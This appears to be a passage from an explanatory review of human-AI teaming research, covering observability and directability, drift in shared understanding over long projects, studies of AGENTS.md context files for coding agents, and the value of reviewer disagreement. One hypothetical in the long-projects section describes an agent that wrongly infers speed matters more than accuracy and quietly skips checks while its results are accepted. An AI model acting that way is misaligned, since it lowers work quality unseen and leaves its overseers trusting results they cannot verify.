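GPT-4.1 was already an old model by then, and newer ones may do better. Each combination of role and view had only ten people, and no human pairs did the same puzzles. Still, the shared view clearly improved the results even though the conversation did not.

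### Observability, predictability and directability

A shared view is one way to make a partner's work observable. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that designers should ensure from the beginning that people can see what a system is doing and will do next (observability), and can redirect it when they need to (directability). Klein and colleagues added that people and machines must be able to predict each other. In *Coactive Design*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2014) made these three requirements the basis of a method for designing robots that work with people.

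Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person with a guide dog. The person can't see and needs the dog to find a safe path. But this arrangement creates a second need, because the person now has to control where the dog goes. The same example can illustrate all three requirements:

- Observability: the person feels through the harness when the dog slows down or swerves.
- Predictability: the dog stops at every kerb, so the person can get ready to step down.
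- Directability: the person can tell the dog to turn left.

Each requirement helps with a different step. Observability helps the partners keep a shared understanding of the situation, predictability helps them time their actions, and directability lets one partner change a chosen action that no longer suits the situation. For example, a guide dog without a harness might avoid every obstacle while its owner still walked into them.

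Each also has a drawback. What people can observe takes up their attention and may not improve the result, as with the visible drawing in the Map Task. Klein and colleagues warn that a system that adapts more to its user may become harder to predict, which can make the user reluctant to adapt in return. Directing an agent can also distract people from their own work. Seven people in the surveillance game gave the agent so many orders that they neglected their own aircraft, and some of them failed the round.

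The evidence for the design method as a whole is limited. Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with their results in the Virtual Robotics Challenge, a DARPA competition among 26 teams. Teams in a competition differ in their engineers and software as well as their design methods, so the results can't show how much any one requirement contributed.

### When a project lasts for months

Agreement can weaken over a long project. Lou, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Visioning Human–Agentic AI Teaming*, argue that this is a particular risk with agents that revise their own plans and whose tools, memory and underlying model may change. They add that repeated updating, which normally brings teammates into closer agreement, can instead make them agree less. Suppose an agent wrongly infers that a researcher cares more about speed than accuracy, and starts to skip checks. The researcher accepts the results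 because they look fine, and the agent treats this as confirmation of its inference. The argument is theoretical, and they present it as a set of research questions.

In *Shared Understanding in Human–AI Teams*, a Microsoft Research paper from November 2026, Lindley, Burlin and colleagues use three cases to argue that giving people and agents the same information does not guarantee them a shared basis for action. A goal may stay in a file long after the team has stopped pursuing it. Someone who was at the meeting where it changed will know this, but an agent that reads the file will not. They use the term "coordination continuity" for how far a team keeps a workable basis for acting together.

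They separate a team's records from the status of those records. The records cover goals, plans, and who can do or decide what. Their status changes. A plan can be current or out of date, accepted or opposed, and two members may judge it differently. People and agents therefore need ways to find out a record's status and to change it, such as asking a question or verifying a result. Lindley and colleagues describe how this plays out over time as a cycle:

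1. Build: the members settle enough to take the next step. They don't have to agree on everything, but they need to know how their differences affect that step.
2. Act: they use what they have settled, which changes the work and sometimes the plan.
3. Drift: their interpretations move apart. This may be harmless or even useful until it leads to actions that don't fit together.
4. Rebuild: they renew their basis for action, possibly keeping more than one interpretation.

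Rebuilding shared understanding after every small change would take too much time. Lindley and colleagues would save it for "consequential moments", when someone is about to rely on a record whose status is uncertain and a mistake would spread or be hard to undo. Handing work to someone else is one of the clearest examples.

The first of their three cases is a small scientific team that works with biological data. The team kept a shared store of documents, and an agent asked the members structured questions before it planned an analysis. Three people gave different answers to one question, which exposed a disagreement before anyone had acted on it. But much of the discussion around the screen never reached the agent's records, and people who took over an analysis often received the results without the reasons behind them.

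The second case is a machine-learning research team whose members realigned at regular meetings. Between meetings, they sometimes thought they were pursuing the same objective when they had slightly different views of the priorities or what would count as success. They often didn't notice until the next meeting. The members said agents could make this worse by producing more code and analysis than any one person could follow.

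The third case is the researchers' own workspace, which they call the Assembly. It held goals, specifications and, by the time they wrote the paper, 186 meeting transcripts. Agents consulted the goal files first. The team's thinking changed in meetings and in conversations with agents, but the goal files often stayed the same.

Lindley and colleagues make eight recommendations. Systems should help people judge whether a record still holds, make clear who has to check what, and preserve useful disagreements. They should capture the reasons for decisions, support clarifying questions, and help teams maintain their conventions. They should be selective about which changes they point out, and prompt a team to rebuild its shared understanding before consequential actions.

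Nobody has yet tested this framework. The researchers developed it partly from these three cases, so the cases can't also confirm it. Two are based on interviews and observations, one with four people and the other with seven, partly analysed with AI. The third is the researchers' account of their own work. None shows that teams do better work when they rebuild more often.

The closest evidence is the 2025 trial of an AI coach, in which selective interruptions improved teams' results. But those teams did short computer tasks with fixed goals, and a research team's goals can change without anyone recording the change.

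### Do written instructions help coding agents?

Software projects offer a partial test of what written records can do. Many contain a context file, often called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, that tells coding agents how the project works. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) compared the results of four combinations of agent and model with and without such a file. It used 300 tasks from well-known projects that had no context files and 138 tasks from 12 lesser-known projects whose developers had added them.

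| Context file | Average change in success rate | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a model, well-known projects | −0.5% | +20% |
| Written by a model, lesser-known projects | −2% | +23% |
| Written by developers, lesser-known projects | +2.4% | up to +19% |

None of the changes in success was statistically reliable, although developers' files did reliably better than the models' files. The agents followed the instructions. They used uv, a Python tool, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files, which explains much of the extra cost. Project overviews did not help them find the relevant code sooner.

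*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) found little difference in pass rates with and without a context file across 288 runs with two agents. Claude Code passed 53% of its attempts without a file and 56% with one in its instructions, while Codex passed 59% and 57%. Khatri's explanation is that when attempts narrowly failed, the agents generally lacked skill rather than information. One agent, for example, built everything the task required but introduced a bug. The study covered only 17 tasks and would have had a 57% chance of detecting a 30-point difference, so it can't rule out a moderate benefit.

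A file may still help when it contains something an agent would not guess. One project's file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes. With the file, Claude Code ran the full set 2.4 times per attempt instead of 3.7, and finished nearly a quarter sooner. Khatri made this small comparison after seeing the data, and the time saved could be due to chance.

Lindley and colleagues cite the result from Gloaguen and colleagues as a sign that written context is necessary but not sufficient for coordinated work. The result supports only the claim that written context is not sufficient, because the agents did about as well without the files. It is also a weak test of coordination, since an agent fixing one isolated problem has few teammates to coordinate with. Neither study compared current files with outdated ones.

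Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out model-written context files for now and limiting human-written ones to requirements that agents can't find elsewhere. Short files should also be easier to keep up to date. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a review of practice, recommends measuring the effect of context files and maintaining them as carefully as a program's configuration. In one of its examples, a guide to a library of agent skills contained three inconsistent counts.

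### Differences worth keeping

Removing every difference between teammates would also remove a way of catching errors. Suppose an agent writes 100 analyses and 10 of them contain a mistake. A reviewer who shares the agent's assumptions finds two of the mistakes and raises no false alarms. A reviewer with different assumptions finds seven, but also questions nine of the 90 correct analyses. If each query takes 20 minutes to settle, the second reviewer's 16 queries take 280 minutes more than the first reviewer's two, or 56 minutes for each of the five extra mistakes caught. That time is well spent if the analyses guide medical treatment, but not if they decide the layout of a newsletter.

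The disaster-relief experiment with two AI advisers is some evidence for this, since people made better decisions when they had to make sense of the conflicting maps for themselves. The differences within the machine-learning team prompted no checks because they were hidden.

Differences between team members are most useful when members are interpreting a situation or reviewing one another's work, and the team can still change course. Differences over who does what and when are much more dangerous, because two people may each leave a job to the other. When there is no time for discussion, a fixed rule about who takes precedence is safer.

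A team can also agree in advance what to do when its members disagree. Trainers teach guide dogs to refuse an order to step into traffic. The owner may think the road is clear when the dog has seen a car, but they don't have to settle who is right before they act, because a refusal means both stay on the kerb.
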